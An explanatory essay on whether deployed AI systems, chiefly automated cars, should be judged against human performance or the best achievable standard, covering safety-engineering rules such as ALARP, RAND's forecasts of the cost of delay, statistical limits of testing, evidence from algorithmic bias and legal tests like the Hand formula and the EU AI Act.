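# Should deployed AI be held to a human baseline or to the best achievable standard?

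## What a comparator is and which standards are in use

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now do work that people used to do, including driving, reading medical scans and giving advice. Before such a system goes into use, a regulator, a buyer or the developer has to decide how good it must be. The comparator is what they measure the system against. A *human baseline* requires the system to do at least as well as specified people doing the same task. A *best achievable standard* requires that no further improvement be available at a reasonable cost. A *fixed target* is a maximum failure rate set in advance, regardless of what people or rival systems achieve.

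Supporters of the human baseline point out that while we wait for a better system, people keep doing the task worse than the available system would. Those who prefer the best achievable standard argue that software should have to do better than people because a developer can fix every copy with one correction, while people are hard to change.

The same system can pass or fail depending on the comparator. In the University of York's *How safe is safe enough?* (2020), the Bosch safety engineer Simon Burton describes an automated car with an increased chance of misclassifying motorway construction workers and driving into them. Most kilometres of motorway have no workers on them, so the car could still have fewer accidents than the average driver and pass a human baseline. If good engineering practice would have removed the fault at modest cost, the car fails a best achievable standard. Burton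 thinks neither a court nor the public would be likely to tolerate such a car.

### Four rates and three tests

For a given task, let *s* be the system's failure rate, *h* the rate of the specified people, *a* the lowest rate achievable at reasonable cost, and *t* a fixed target. The human baseline requires *s* ≤ *h*, the best achievable standard requires *s* ≤ *a*, and the fixed target requires *s* ≤ *t*. The table gives invented rates, in failures per million tasks.

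| Case | *s* | *h* | *a* | *t* | *s* ≤ *h* | *s* ≤ *a* | *s* ≤ *t* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early release, cheap fixes not yet made | 60 | 100 | 20 | 10 | pass | fail | fail |
| Same system after the cheap fixes | 20 | 100 | 20 | 10 | pass | pass | fail |
| Early release under a lenient target | 60 | 100 | 20 | 80 | pass | fail | pass |
| A task that people do very well | 40 | 10 | 40 | 50 | fail | pass | pass |

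Most of the argument over comparators concerns the early release, a system that is better than people but worse than it could be made at little extra cost. The last row shows a case that is easy to overlook. Where the technology is still poor, the best achievable rate of harm, *a*, is higher than the human rate, *h*, so a system can be as good as anyone can reasonably make it and still do four times as much damage as the people it would replace. The best achievable standard is stricter than the human baseline only where machines can already do better than people at a reasonable price.

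None of the comparators is fixed. The value of *h* depends on whose performance counts. The average driver gives a different figure from the careful and competent driver, a legal benchmark that excludes drunk and distracted drivers. The value of *a* falls as safety measures get cheaper, and the authority that set *t* can revise it.

### Rules from safety engineering

Engineers had to choose comparators long before AI. *Macroscopic Safety Requirements for Highly Automated Driving* (Junietz, Steininger and Winner, 2019) applies three established rules, ALARP, GAMAB and MEM, from the European railway standard EN 50126 to automated cars. A fourth rule, positive risk balance, comes from the debate on automated driving.

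**ALARP** ("as low as reasonably practicable") is the most developed form of the best achievable standard. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, guidance by Britain's Health and Safety Executive for its own staff, takes the test from a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment, *Edwards v. National Coal Board*. The owner of a hazard weighs the risk against the money, time and trouble of averting it, and may leave out a safety measure only by showing a "gross disproportion" between the two. For example, spending £1 million would be grossly disproportionate to spare five employees bruised knees, but not to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people.

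Under ALARP, the owner of a risk may have to pay for a measure even if its costs exceed its benefits, whereas ordinary cost-benefit analysis would not recommend it. The larger the initial risk, the more the costs can exceed the benefits before the owner is excused. Haugen and Rausand, in *Risk acceptance criteria*, multiply the benefits by a factor of 10 for risks close to the upper acceptable limit. Suppose a software correction costs £4 million and prevents harm worth £1 million. Under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the developer would not make it. With a factor of 10 the developer has to make it, but with a factor of 2, for a smaller risk, the developer does not.

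ALARP also has limits at both ends. *Risk Acceptance Criteria and Risk Based Damage Stability* (Spouge and Skjong, 2015) describes the British framework, which HSE first published for nuclear power stations in 1987. Above a yearly risk of death of 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public, HSE permits an activity only in exceptional circumstances. Below 1 in a million, it does not normally expect further reductions. Costs are weighed between these figures, so in practice ALARP is a best achievable standard inside two fixed targets.

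"Best achievable" also does not mean the best that anyone has achieved. HSE warns its inspectors not to treat a high standard as ALARP just because a few employers have adopted it, and ALARP does not require every conceivable safeguard. Applied to AI, this would mean that one developer's unusually strict precautions would not bind its rivals until a regulator had judged them to be good practice.

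**GAMAB**, *globalement au moins aussi bon*, is a French rule for transport: a new system must be at least as good overall as any equivalent existing one. "Overall" means that a designer may accept more of one risk in return for less of another. If the existing system is a human driver, GAMAB becomes a human baseline. Burton notes the objection that automated driving may be a fundamentally new technology rather than a replacement for the driver, in which case the rule has no obvious reference system. Spouge and Skjong make a related point about the version French railways use. It aims for steady improvement by forbidding any step backwards, but whether improvement follows depends on which existing system the assessor picks.

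**Minimum endogenous mortality (MEM)** sets a numerical limit, which changes as medicine and safety improve and depends on which deaths analysts count. Death rates in industrial countries are lowest at about age ten, and MEM allows a new technical system to add only a small fraction to that minimum. EN 50126 sets the fraction at one twentieth because people live with several technical systems at once. Haugen and Rausand give the traditional minimum as 2 deaths per 10,000 people a year, so a new system may add at most 1 in 100,000. Junietz and colleagues use newer mortality tables and arrive at a limit of 2.5 in a million, which is four times as strict. Haugen and Rausand also count only deaths from technology, work, transport, sport and the like, while Junietz and colleagues start from mortality rates by age and sex.

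Other industries set their targets directly, as numerical limits on risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) cites the British nuclear industry, which treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable, and American aviation, which allows at most one catastrophic failure condition per billion flight-hours.

**Positive risk balance** is the condition that total harm with the system is lower than total harm with human performance. It goes back to the German transport ministry's ethics commission on automated driving, which concluded in 2017 that licensing automated driving is unjustifiable unless it promises less harm than human driving. The car industry adopted the idea in its white paper *Safety First for Automated Driving*. According to *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), the white paper's definition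 includes having fewer crashes on average than an average human driver. Positive risk balance is still in use, and *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) lists it beside GAMAB as a way to use a risk estimate.

To calculate the balance, an analyst multiplies how often each driving situation arises by the probability of a crash in it and by the severity of that crash, then adds up the results. The balance is positive if the system's total is lower than the human one. The severity weights can decide the outcome. For example, over some distance human drivers might cause 5 deaths and 100 serious injuries, and the system 6 deaths and 60 serious injuries. Junietz and colleagues assume that a death in an accident counts as ten injuries, though they note that no standard weighting exists. With that weighting, the totals are 150 for human drivers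 and 120 for the system, so the system passes. If a death counts as a hundred injuries, the totals are 600 and 660, and the system fails.

A total also doesn't show who gets hurt or how. Philip Koopman, an engineer, and William Widen, a law professor, illustrate this with invented cases. In one, automated cars halve all road deaths, but every remaining victim is a child getting on or off a school bus. In another, pedestrian deaths fall by 90%, but every remaining death involves an automated car rolling through a stop sign. In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, Koopman and Widen (2024) conclude that a positive risk balance is necessary for broad acceptance but not sufficient. They concede that the cases are extreme, but the cases do show that a system can pass a test of total harm and still cause harm that was easy to prevent.

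All of these rules also depend on the unit used to measure risk. Spouge and Skjong compare European railways, which in effect hold the accident *rate* steady, with European air traffic control, which aims to stop the *number* of accidents from rising. If traffic doubles, the railways may have twice as many accidents, while air traffic control has to halve its accident rate per flight. Software that runs in many copies has the same problem. Fraunhofer's *Safetronic 2025*, a preview of a conference on vehicle safety, considers a fleet of more than 100,000 cars, each using a driver-assistance system for more than 1,000 hours. The fleet's total is at least 100 million hours, so even if the system fails only once in 100 million hours, a rate no single owner would notice, an accident should be expected somewhere in the fleet. The preview describes a proposal to set the target failure rate so low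 that no critical event would be expected in realistic use of the whole series.

The most capable general-purpose AI systems have no agreed comparator. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers mostly set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger safeguards, rather than limits on how often harm may occur. Many also estimate marginal risk, the risk a system adds compared with a chosen baseline, but they choose different baselines. One developer uses human performance, another uses its own previous model, and a third uses a competitor's model.

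### Deploying, fixing and paying

Arguments about which standard AI should meet often conflate three questions: whether to deploy a system, what its developer must keep fixing after deployment, and who pays when it causes harm. The answers need not use the same comparator.

The go/no-go decision is the choice to deploy a system, to withhold it, or to deploy it under conditions. It compares the world with the system to the world without it, and the human rate *h* matters because people will go on doing the work if the system is withheld. Once the system is running, that comparison is much less useful for deciding whether to correct a known fault. That decision depends on what the correction costs and how much harm it prevents, which is the ALARP calculation. HSE treats "safe enough" and continual improvement as separate exercises, although it expects owners to review new safety measures from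 time to time and adopt those whose cost is not grossly disproportionate. One can therefore consistently say that an automated car should be on the road today and that its maker is wrong to leave a cheap correction undone. However, a known fault can reopen the go/no-go decision, because a developer that cannot bring the risk down to an acceptable level may have to halt deployment or recall the system.

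Compensation for harm is decided differently. Koopman and Widen define negligence as taking less care than a person of ordinary prudence would have taken in the same circumstances. A court applies that test to a single crash, not to a fleet's yearly total, so a car that ran a stop sign and hit someone may have driven negligently even if its model saves hundreds of lives a year. Lawmakers can also assign the cost of a crash without anyone being found negligent. The German commission placed responsibility for the safety of automated driving on manufacturers rather than on the people in the car. Such a rule gives manufacturers a reason to keep fixing faults, but it does not determine whether the car should have been on the road.

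### What testing can prove

Passing any of the three tests requires an estimate of *s*, which is hard to get when failures are rare. If a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, independently of the other trials, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the upper bound on *p*, at 95% confidence, after *n* trials without a failure. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the upper bound is about 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three. A system with no failures in 300 trials may still fail once in a hundred. If one failure occurs in the *n* trials, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*.

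Koopman (2023), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Autonomous Vehicles?*, gives the American rate for 2019 as 1.10 road deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a developer would need about 270 million miles without a death to show that its cars are no deadlier than that. A test of 10 million miles proves very little. Human drivers would average about a tenth of a death over that distance, and a test without a death only puts an upper bound of 30 deaths per 100 million miles on the system's rate, about 27 times the human rate. A car five times as deadly as the average driver would more likely than not finish the test without a death.

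The amount of testing required grows in direct proportion to the strictness of the standard. If the best achievable rate is a tenth of the human rate, the distance grows to 2.7 billion miles. A target of one failure in a billion hours requires 3 billion hours without a failure, or more than 340,000 years of continuous running. A regulator that insisted on proof by testing alone would in effect forbid deployment.

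Less serious events are more frequent, so comparing their rates takes fewer miles. The same statistics record about 187 police-reported crashes for every death, so roughly 1.5 million crash-free miles would be enough to match the human crash rate. But Koopman and Widen question how well crash rates predict deaths. They also question the assumption that events are independent, because a faulty update or a power cut that darkens the traffic lights can affect hundreds of cars at once, which has no real equivalent among human drivers. Burton points out that the test mileage would have to start again with every change to the system. Being easy to correct is a reason to hold such systems to a stricter standard, but each correction also makes the existing evidence out of date.

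ALARP avoids part of this problem, because a developer can argue, without first measuring a tiny failure rate, that it has made every worthwhile improvement. The evidence is a record of hazards, safeguards and costs. An assessor can inspect this record before launch, but it relies on judgement and cannot cover hazards that nobody thought of. Junietz and colleagues derive acceptable risk levels for automated cars and conclude that no one can prove the cars meet any of them before they enter the market. They recommend monitoring every vehicle in use and issuing a correction whenever a safety problem appears.

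## The case for deploying AI once it does better than people

Supporters of the human baseline argue that regulators who delay a better-than-human AI system should take into account the mistakes people make in the meantime. If people fail 100 times per million tasks and the system fails 60 times, every million tasks left to people during the delay result in 40 more failures than if the system had done them.

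The economist Harold Demsetz made the general form of this argument in *Information and Efficiency* (1969), a reply to Kenneth Arrow's claim that free markets invest too little in research. Demsetz objected that Arrow had compared real markets with an ideal without asking whether any real alternative would do better. He called this the "nirvana approach" and wanted economists to compare real institutions with each other. By the same reasoning, a regulator can learn little from an automated car's faults without comparing them with those of the person who would otherwise drive. *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016), a commentary from the American research organisation RAND, adds that perfection may be unattainable, or too expensive for any developer, in which case requiring it would end the industry.

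In 2017 the German ethics commission gave this comparison official standing with a rule, quoted by Junietz and colleagues, that automated driving must promise less harm than human driving. The rule sets a minimum and does not imply that every car that meets it should get a licence. The commission also held that residual risks which technology cannot avoid should not prevent introduction if the overall balance is positive. That allowance does not cover a fault the maker could have removed cheaply, so the commission's position lies somewhere between the human baseline and the best achievable standard.

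In *Compare AI to Average Humans, Not the Best Human*, the usability specialist Nielsen argues that AI need only outperform the person who is available, typically an average performer. In a remote village nobody may be available, so even a mediocre system could be an improvement. Nielsen also tries to estimate how many deaths delay causes. He starts from a study in which Waymo's driverless cars had 93% fewer bodily injury claims per mile than human drivers, assumes that deaths would fall by the same proportion, and concludes that delay kills almost 40,000 Americans a year. That figure would hold only if automated cars did all the driving, and replacing a country's cars takes decades.

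### RAND's forecast of the cost of waiting

In RAND's *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves compared three policies for allowing automated cars into consumer use, taking into account how slowly the cars would spread. One policy allows cars that are 10% safer than the average human driver, and the other two wait until the cars are 75% or 90% safer.

*RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) describes a model that calculates the deaths in each year with and without automated cars. The user supplies the growth of traffic, the changing safety of ordinary cars, when and how widely automated cars spread, whether they make people travel more, how safe they are at first and later, and whether their owners can upgrade them. The model does not predict any of these inputs, so Kalra and Groves ran it on 500 different combinations.

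The 10% policy saved more lives than the stricter policies in nearly all combinations in the short term and in every combination in the long term. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* (2017) puts the gain at thousands of lives over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30. It also quotes the report, which gives a higher short-term gain of up to hundreds of thousands of lives and a long-term gain of more than half a million in many cases.

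Two of the scenarios appear in detail in RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017).

| | Early launch | Late launch |
|---|---|---|
| Year of launch | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at launch | 10% better than the average driver | almost perfect |
| Year in which the cars are almost perfect | 2035 | 2040 |
| Years from launch until they drive 80% of miles | 40 | 30 |
| American lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

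Waiting leads to 520,000 more deaths in this comparison, even though buyers adopt the better cars more quickly. Nobody could buy such a car in 2020, so the totals are now a historical forecast, useful for showing which assumptions matter. RAND disclosed that Kalra's spouse had co-founded Nuro, a company that develops automated vehicles, and stated that neither he nor the company had influenced the work.

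### Which assumptions carry the result

In any year, the number of lives saved is the number of road deaths expected without automated cars, multiplied by the share of miles that the cars drive and by their safety gain over human drivers. This simple product comes close to RAND's totals. Let the share of miles rise in a straight line to 80%, and let the early cars' safety gain rise in a straight line from 10% to 90% by 2035. With an average of 52,000 deaths a year, a figure chosen to match RAND's first total, the early launch saves 1.09 million lives by 2070. The late launch then comes out at 560,000, close to RAND's 580,000. (More than 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016, but traffic grows in RAND's scenario.)

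In the first month, the cars would save less than one life, because so few people would own one. But if a month's delay sets back the whole later spread of the cars by a month, the additional deaths by 2070 would equal the number of lives the cars save in a month at their peak, which is 52,000 × 0.8 × 0.9 ÷ 12, or about 3,100. So the argument that every month of delay means more deaths is mostly about people decades from now, and it fails to the extent that adoption can catch up after a later launch.

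Kalra and Groves also assumed that the cars learn faster when more of them are on the road. In Consumer Watchdog's *Self-Driving Cars Could Save Lives Even Before They’re Perfected, Report Says*, Kalra compares the cars with new human drivers, who get a licence at a fairly low standard because they need to be on the road to become good. Even if the early cars learned no faster than cars in testing, and became almost perfect in 2040 instead of 2035, the early launch would still save about 1.07 million lives.

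However, the result depends on the cars improving after launch. If they permanently stayed only 10% safer than people, the early launch would save just 125,000 lives by 2070, and waiting would be far better. The case for launching at slightly better than human performance therefore relies, like the fixability argument, on developers being able to keep correcting software after they release it.

A short wait would do little harm. RAND found that deaths under the strict and permissive policies might be comparable if the cars improved rapidly without widespread deployment, but considered this implausible. In the rough calculation above, an almost perfect car launched in 2025 and adopted as quickly as in RAND's late launch would save 1.12 million lives, slightly more than the early launch.

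Aviation offers some evidence that new technology improves in service. Junietz and colleagues describe Airbus data in which each new generation of airliners began with a higher fatal accident rate than the aircraft already flying, but had the lowest rate of all after five to ten years. They think a much stricter approval process would have prevented this progress. They also note that airlines and authorities report accidents and critical situations strictly, which lets engineers find and correct faults. A car maker could not count on the same improvement without similar reporting.

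### Backlash and limited deployment

RAND's totals do not account for the possibility that an early death turns the public against the cars. Groves told Consumer Watchdog that if people were not ready for such deaths, the technology might go "on ice for 20 years". Kalra thought the right standard was probably somewhere between just better than average and nearly perfect.

The same rough calculation shows how likely a backlash would have to be to make waiting the better choice. If regulators banned the cars in 2022 and readmitted almost perfect ones in 2042, the early launch would save about 490,000 lives by 2070, 70,000 fewer than waiting until 2040. Without a ban, it would save 530,000 more than waiting. The early launch therefore saves more lives on average unless the chance of a ban is above roughly 88%. If the ban were permanent, that threshold would be about 49%.

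Kalra's middle course can also save more lives on average than an immediate launch. Delaying the launch by five years would save about 190,000 fewer than the full 1.09 million lives, but the delay would be worthwhile if, for example, it cut the chance of a permanent ban from 30% to 15%. Nobody knows these chances, and a delay would help only if it made the public more tolerant of the remaining crashes.

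The industry has since faced one serious backlash. In October 2023 California suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and General Motors later stopped funding the service. The blog post *My Automated Vehicle Safety Prediction for 2024* (2023) judged that the industry's usual answer to critics, that it was busy saving lives, had failed catastrophically that year. Other companies carried on, and Eno Center for Transportation's *Shared Roadways Platforms and Benefits Integrating Autonomous Travel Choices* (2026) describes robotaxis as expanding through geofenced services, which operate only inside set boundaries.

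Such services are a third option that RAND's comparison of launch policies leaves out. A city can admit a few hundred cars on streets where they have done well, and enlarge the area as evidence comes in. A serious fault then affects fewer people, and the developer still gains experience. But the direct benefit is also small. If cars that are 90% safer than human drivers drove 1% of all miles, they would save fewer than 500 American lives a year, based on the figures above.

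Defenders of the human baseline can accept limited deployment if the test is applied area by area. A service that does better than human drivers in Phoenix passes there, however it would perform in a Boston snowstorm. They would object only if a regulator kept the fleet small after there was enough evidence that the service passed. Even then, the harm may be smaller than RAND's figures suggest, because a robotaxi company can add cars without waiting for households to replace their own.

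### Correcting faults before or after launch

Demsetz's argument works well against a demand for perfection. It is weaker against the best achievable standard, because a version of the system without its easily fixed faults is a real alternative and may be only weeks away.

In the early release example, people fail *h* = 100 times per million tasks, the system fails *s* = 60 times, and a cheap correction would reduce that to *a* = 20. The correction takes *m* months if a regulator demands it before launch, and *L* months if the developer makes it after launch. At a million tasks a month, waiting causes (*h* − *a*) × *m* more failures than using the corrected system from the start, and launching at once causes (*s* − *a*) × *L* more. Launching at once therefore causes fewer failures if 40*L* < 80*m*, which means the correction must take less than twice as long after launch as it would have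 taken before.

If a two-month correction takes a year once the system is on sale, the early launch causes 480 extra failures, compared with 160 if the developer had waited. A defender of early deployment therefore needs a way to make the developer finish the correction on time, such as a licence that expires if the developer misses a deadline.

### Objections to counting lives

Some critics reject judging deployment by total deaths. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) says that perhaps the strongest argument against research into the ethics of automated cars is that it might delay them and the lives they would save, but it disputes this argument. Like Koopman and Widen, it points out that total deaths could fall while one group, such as cyclists, fares worse. It adds that the argument rests on the assumption that saving the most lives is always the right aim, whereas people often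 judge by other values. A defender can meet the first objection by requiring less harm for each group of road users as well as in total, which is still a human baseline but a stricter one. The second objection is a moral disagreement that forecasts can't settle, but anyone who prefers a policy with more deaths has to explain what justifies them.

In *AI vs. Human Drivers*, Schneier raises the objection that a drug company cannot sidestep the rules on trials by arguing that patients would die of cancer anyway. He finds both this and the opposing argument compelling. The comparison with drugs is strongest before anyone knows whether the new product is better. Once a trial has shown that a drug works, regulators do not normally withhold it because chemists might improve it. It may take a long time to establish that self-driving cars are better than human drivers. RAND acknowledged in 2017 that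 there was no accepted method for telling whether a car was safer than a human driver.

### Work without an agreed measure

Driving can be judged by crash rates, but much of the work that companies now give to AI agents has no agreed measure of failure. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) argue that human performance is the most workable standard for such work. They studied the regulation of online platforms, data protection and financial services, along with the EU's AI Act.

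If a rule prescribes an outcome, the test is the same for a person and an AI system. Rules that ask for "reasonable care" or best efforts are harder to apply to AI, because judges apply them by imagining what they would have done in the person's position, and they cannot do this for an AI system. Where performance is measurable, as in reading medical scans, Reed and colleagues suggest a numerical minimum that would probably start at the human level and could rise later. For most other work, they propose that the system perform at least as well as a human would in the same situation.

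This test has the advantage that experts in the field can apply it without needing a failure rate. An experienced loan officer can say whether a competent colleague would have approved a particular loan. Reed and colleagues add that society already accepts this level of performance, and that firms already accept the risk that an employee goes rogue. They would even consider a lower bar where experts are scarce. For example, a diagnostic system slightly worse than the average specialist might be acceptable if patients got their diagnosis much sooner. They offer the standard as workable for now, and say they are posing the question rather than answering it.

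Reed and colleagues' baseline differs slightly from the one in RAND's model. Expert reviewers ask what a competent person would have done, and the average person may do worse. Reed and colleagues say that Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 explicitly sets out their standard, and the Act refers to careful and competent drivers rather than average ones.

The comparison with a rogue employee is less convincing, because one employee's bad judgement does not spread to every other firm. Reed and colleagues themselves warn that agents trained on overlapping data could adopt the same strategy at many firms at once and set off rapid market movements. An expert who reviewed the agents' decisions one at a time might find nothing wrong with any of them. A defender of the human baseline could compare the agents as a group with the workforce they replace. But that comparison needs a measure of total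 harm, and Reed and colleagues turned to expert review because most activities have no agreed measure.

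## The case for holding fixable systems to the best achievable standard

An AI system that does better than people can still cause harm that its developer could easily have prevented. Supporters of the best achievable standard see no reason to excuse that harm because people would have caused more. Their main argument, the fixability argument, has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Anyone who can prevent harm at a cost that is low compared with the harm should do so.
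2. A developer can find a fault in an AI system, correct it once and send the correction to every copy.
3. Correcting the same fault in people means changing them one at a time, which costs more and often fails.
4. Therefore, an AI system should meet a stricter standard than the people it replaces. Its developer should make every correction that is available at a reasonable cost, even if the system already does better than people.

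A defender of the human baseline can accept the moral premise about preventing harm. The premises about software and people are factual and may be true of some faults but not others.

The conclusion concerns what a developer has to fix. Concluding that a regulator should also keep the system out of use until it is fixed requires the further premise that waiting causes less harm than using the uncorrected system.

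### Evidence from discrimination

The best-known evidence for the factual premises comes from research on racial bias. In *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People*, Mullainathan (2019) compares two studies he co-wrote. In the older one, he and Marianne Bertrand answered real job advertisements with fictitious résumés, half of them with distinctively black names. Applicants with white names received 50% more calls for interview. The newer study examined an algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care, affecting roughly 100 million people. It rated black patients as lower risk than equally sick white patients because its designers had used health spending to measure sickness, and the country spends less on black patients who are just as ill. Removing the bias would more than double the number of black patients who received extra help.

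Detecting the employers' bias took months of faxing résumés and waiting for calls, and the result was an average that did not identify any one firm as at fault. To test the algorithm, the researchers ran patient records through it and compared the results by race. The researchers and the manufacturer then each built a prototype that would correct the bias, and many health systems accepted the researchers' free help in building a fairer version. Mullainathan knows of no comparable remedy for the employers and says implicit bias training has a modest effect at best.

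One algorithm is not much evidence about algorithms in general, and this one's fault was unusually simple because it came from a single choice of what to predict. The researchers were also able to study the algorithm from the inside, which Mullainathan's talk *Discrimination by Algorithm and People* (2019) describes as very rare.

*Discrimination In The Age Of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan et al., 2019) distinguishes the algorithm that scores applicants, the "screener", from the one that builds it out of past data, the "trainer". With access to both, the paper explains, an investigator can change one feature of an application, run the screener again and see whether the score changes. They can also look up which data the trainer used and what outcome its designers told it to predict. Nobody can rerun a hiring manager's decision like this, and managers may not know their own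 reasons.

However, an investigator can do these things only if the developer has kept the data and design records and has to hand them over. Kleinberg and colleagues warn that without rules requiring this, discrimination could become even harder to detect than it is now. Mullainathan wrote in 2019 that the United States lacked the necessary regulation, and called for a well-funded agency with trained auditors. The cost of correcting software therefore includes record-keeping and audits.

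People's decisions can also be audited to some extent. *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2026) proposes a statistical method for detecting when a person or an algorithm favours one group over similarly qualified members of another. Finding a person's bias this way does not make it easier to correct.

Mullainathan and Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that well-regulated algorithms can reduce discrimination. That is mainly a reason to use algorithms, and neither source concludes that they must be as good as they can reasonably be made. But one of their examples shows what this stricter standard would add. In his talk, Mullainathan describes an algorithm that predicts which defendants in New York would commit crimes if released before trial. In a simulation, it could cut crime by about a quarter without jailing more people than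 judges did, or jail about 40% fewer people without increasing crime. At the judges' release rate, though, it treated minority defendants slightly worse than the judges had. When the researchers required equal release rates for all races, the algorithm kept nearly all of its advantage.

A regulator who applied a human baseline and looked only at crime and jail numbers would pass the original algorithm. It would fail the best achievable standard because its designers could have removed the racial disparity with almost no loss in performance. Mullainathan concludes that designers must build equity into the algorithm's objective, since an algorithm optimises only the objective it is given.

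Masley, in *It's much easier to hold computers accountable*, extends the comparison beyond bias. He is replying to a popular slogan, apparently from an old IBM presentation, that a computer can never be held accountable. Masley argues that punishment is only a means to better behaviour, and that companies have more effective means with computers, since they can record everything a car does and reprogram it after one mistake. Doing the same to people would be monstrous, so their rights, as well as the expense, limit how they can be corrected. One reader objects in a comment below the essay that engineers cannot point to the line of code behind a modern system's decision, so they cannot be sure that a correction will hold.

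Masley comes closer to the conclusion of the fixability argument than Mullainathan does. He observes that people already hold computers to much higher standards of accountability, and wants to "keep it that way". But he also defends driverless cars, and estimates that human drivers run over animals 75 to 150 times as often per mile as Waymo's cars do. His essay does not suggest that such cars should stay off the road until their makers have fixed every fault that is cheap to fix.

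### The Hand formula

Requiring more of software than of people may look inconsistent, but a single rule can lead to both demands. Judge Learned Hand set out such a rule in the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a federal appeals court's decision about a barge that broke loose from a pier in New York and sank. Under the Hand formula, it is negligent to leave out a precaution if

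*B* < *P* × *L*,

where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* is the probability of an accident without it, and *L* is the size of the loss. According to Feldman and Kim, in *The Hand Rule and United States v. Carroll Towing Co. Reconsidered*, scholars of law and economics regard the opinion as the first use of cost-benefit analysis to decide negligence, although Hand's own test differed somewhat from the modern one. The modern test compares the cost of each additional precaution with the harm that it would prevent.

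Suppose automated cars drive 100 million miles a year, and a $2 million software correction would prevent 10 injuries a year. In the first year, the correction costs $200,000 per injury prevented. Now suppose 10,000 people drive those miles instead, and retraining them would prevent the same 10 injuries. At $1,000 each, the training costs $10 million, or $1 million per injury prevented. If preventing an injury is worth $500,000, the formula requires the software correction but not the training.

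The difference is that the software correction costs the same however many cars receive it, while training costs rise with the number of drivers. The first-year costs below assume that each driver covers 10,000 miles a year.

| Miles driven in a year | Injuries prevented | Cost per injury, software | Cost per injury, training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 million | 2 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 40 million | 4 | $500,000 | $1,000,000 |
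| 100 million | 10 | $200,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 1 billion | 100 | $20,000 | $1,000,000 |

Counting only the first year, the formula does not require the software correction for a fleet that drives less than 40 million miles a year. A small pilot service could therefore leave a fault unfixed that a large fleet would have to fix, though anyone planning to expand the service should also count the miles driven in later years.

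The formula can also place heavy demands on people. If the training stayed effective for three years, it would cost about $333,000 per injury prevented, and the formula would require drivers to take it too. ALARP would also require the training if the regulator multiplied the benefits by 10, because a precaution could then cost up to $5 million per injury prevented. Some faults in machines are also expensive to correct. If the cars needed a new $1,000 sensor instead of new software, equipping 10,000 of them would cost as much as retraining 10,000 drivers. "Fixable" therefore describes a particular fault more accurately than a whole system.

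### Where the law already requires the best achievable

American product liability law has a test much like the fixability argument. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of the law that the American Law Institute published in 1998, a product's design is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced its foreseeable risks and omitting it made the product unreasonably dangerous. Many states use a version of this test, while others ask whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect.

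The test compares a product with a better version of itself. Burton's automated car, for example, has fewer accidents than the average driver but sometimes misclassifies construction workers. If a modest design change would have prevented a worker's death, the maker would gain little by showing that human drivers kill more workers. However, the test only settles who pays after someone has been hurt, and lawyers have disputed whether software sold on its own counts as a product.

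A company also can't defend itself just by showing that its competitors are equally careless. Hand established this in the Second Circuit's *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs were towing coal barges when a gale struck, and two barges sank. Weather forecasts went out by radio twice a day, and four other tows had taken shelter. The two tugs received no forecasts because their only radios, which were the captains' own, were broken.

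Only one shipping line supplied its tugs with radios, so the owner could point out that most of the industry had none. Hand replied that a whole industry may have been too slow to adopt a new device, and that it "never may set its own tests". A reliable radio cost little and gave the tows great protection. He added that there was no settled custom anyway, because some tugs had radios and others did not.

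Hand's view is stricter than HSE's guidance on ALARP, under which a precaution is not compulsory just because a few employers have adopted it. He thought when some owners had seen the need for a device, a court could at least hold that they were right and the others too slack. By his reasoning, a court could use one AI developer's cheap and effective safeguard as evidence against its rivals, even before it became common.

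The opinion also treats equipment differently from human judgement. Hand accepted the masters' choice about whether to turn back once the storm had begun, on the principle that a master's decision stands unless it is plainly wrong, but he did not excuse the missing radios. He gave no theory of fixability, but the two rulings are consistent with holding people to a stricter standard for faults they can more easily fix, since a tug owner can buy a radio more easily than give a master better judgement in a gale.

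EU regulation includes a similar requirement. Article 9 of the AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, education and credit scoring. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 9*, requires developers to eliminate or reduce the risks they identify "in as far as technically feasible" through design and development. The remaining risk must also be "judged to be acceptable". Developers must test their systems against measures and thresholds they set beforehand. Article 9 therefore combines a best achievable standard with something like a fixed target, and has no exemption for systems that do better than people.

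Read literally, "technically feasible" is stricter than ALARP, because a safeguard can be feasible and still ruinously expensive. But another paragraph limits the article to risks that developers can reasonably reduce through design or by giving users adequate technical information. While the Act was being negotiated, *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* criticised the Commission's original approach to acceptable risk as unworkable and supported amendments that would let developers weigh costs against benefits. The final text includes the word "reasonably" but no formula for weighing costs, so courts and regulators will have to decide how much a developer must spend.

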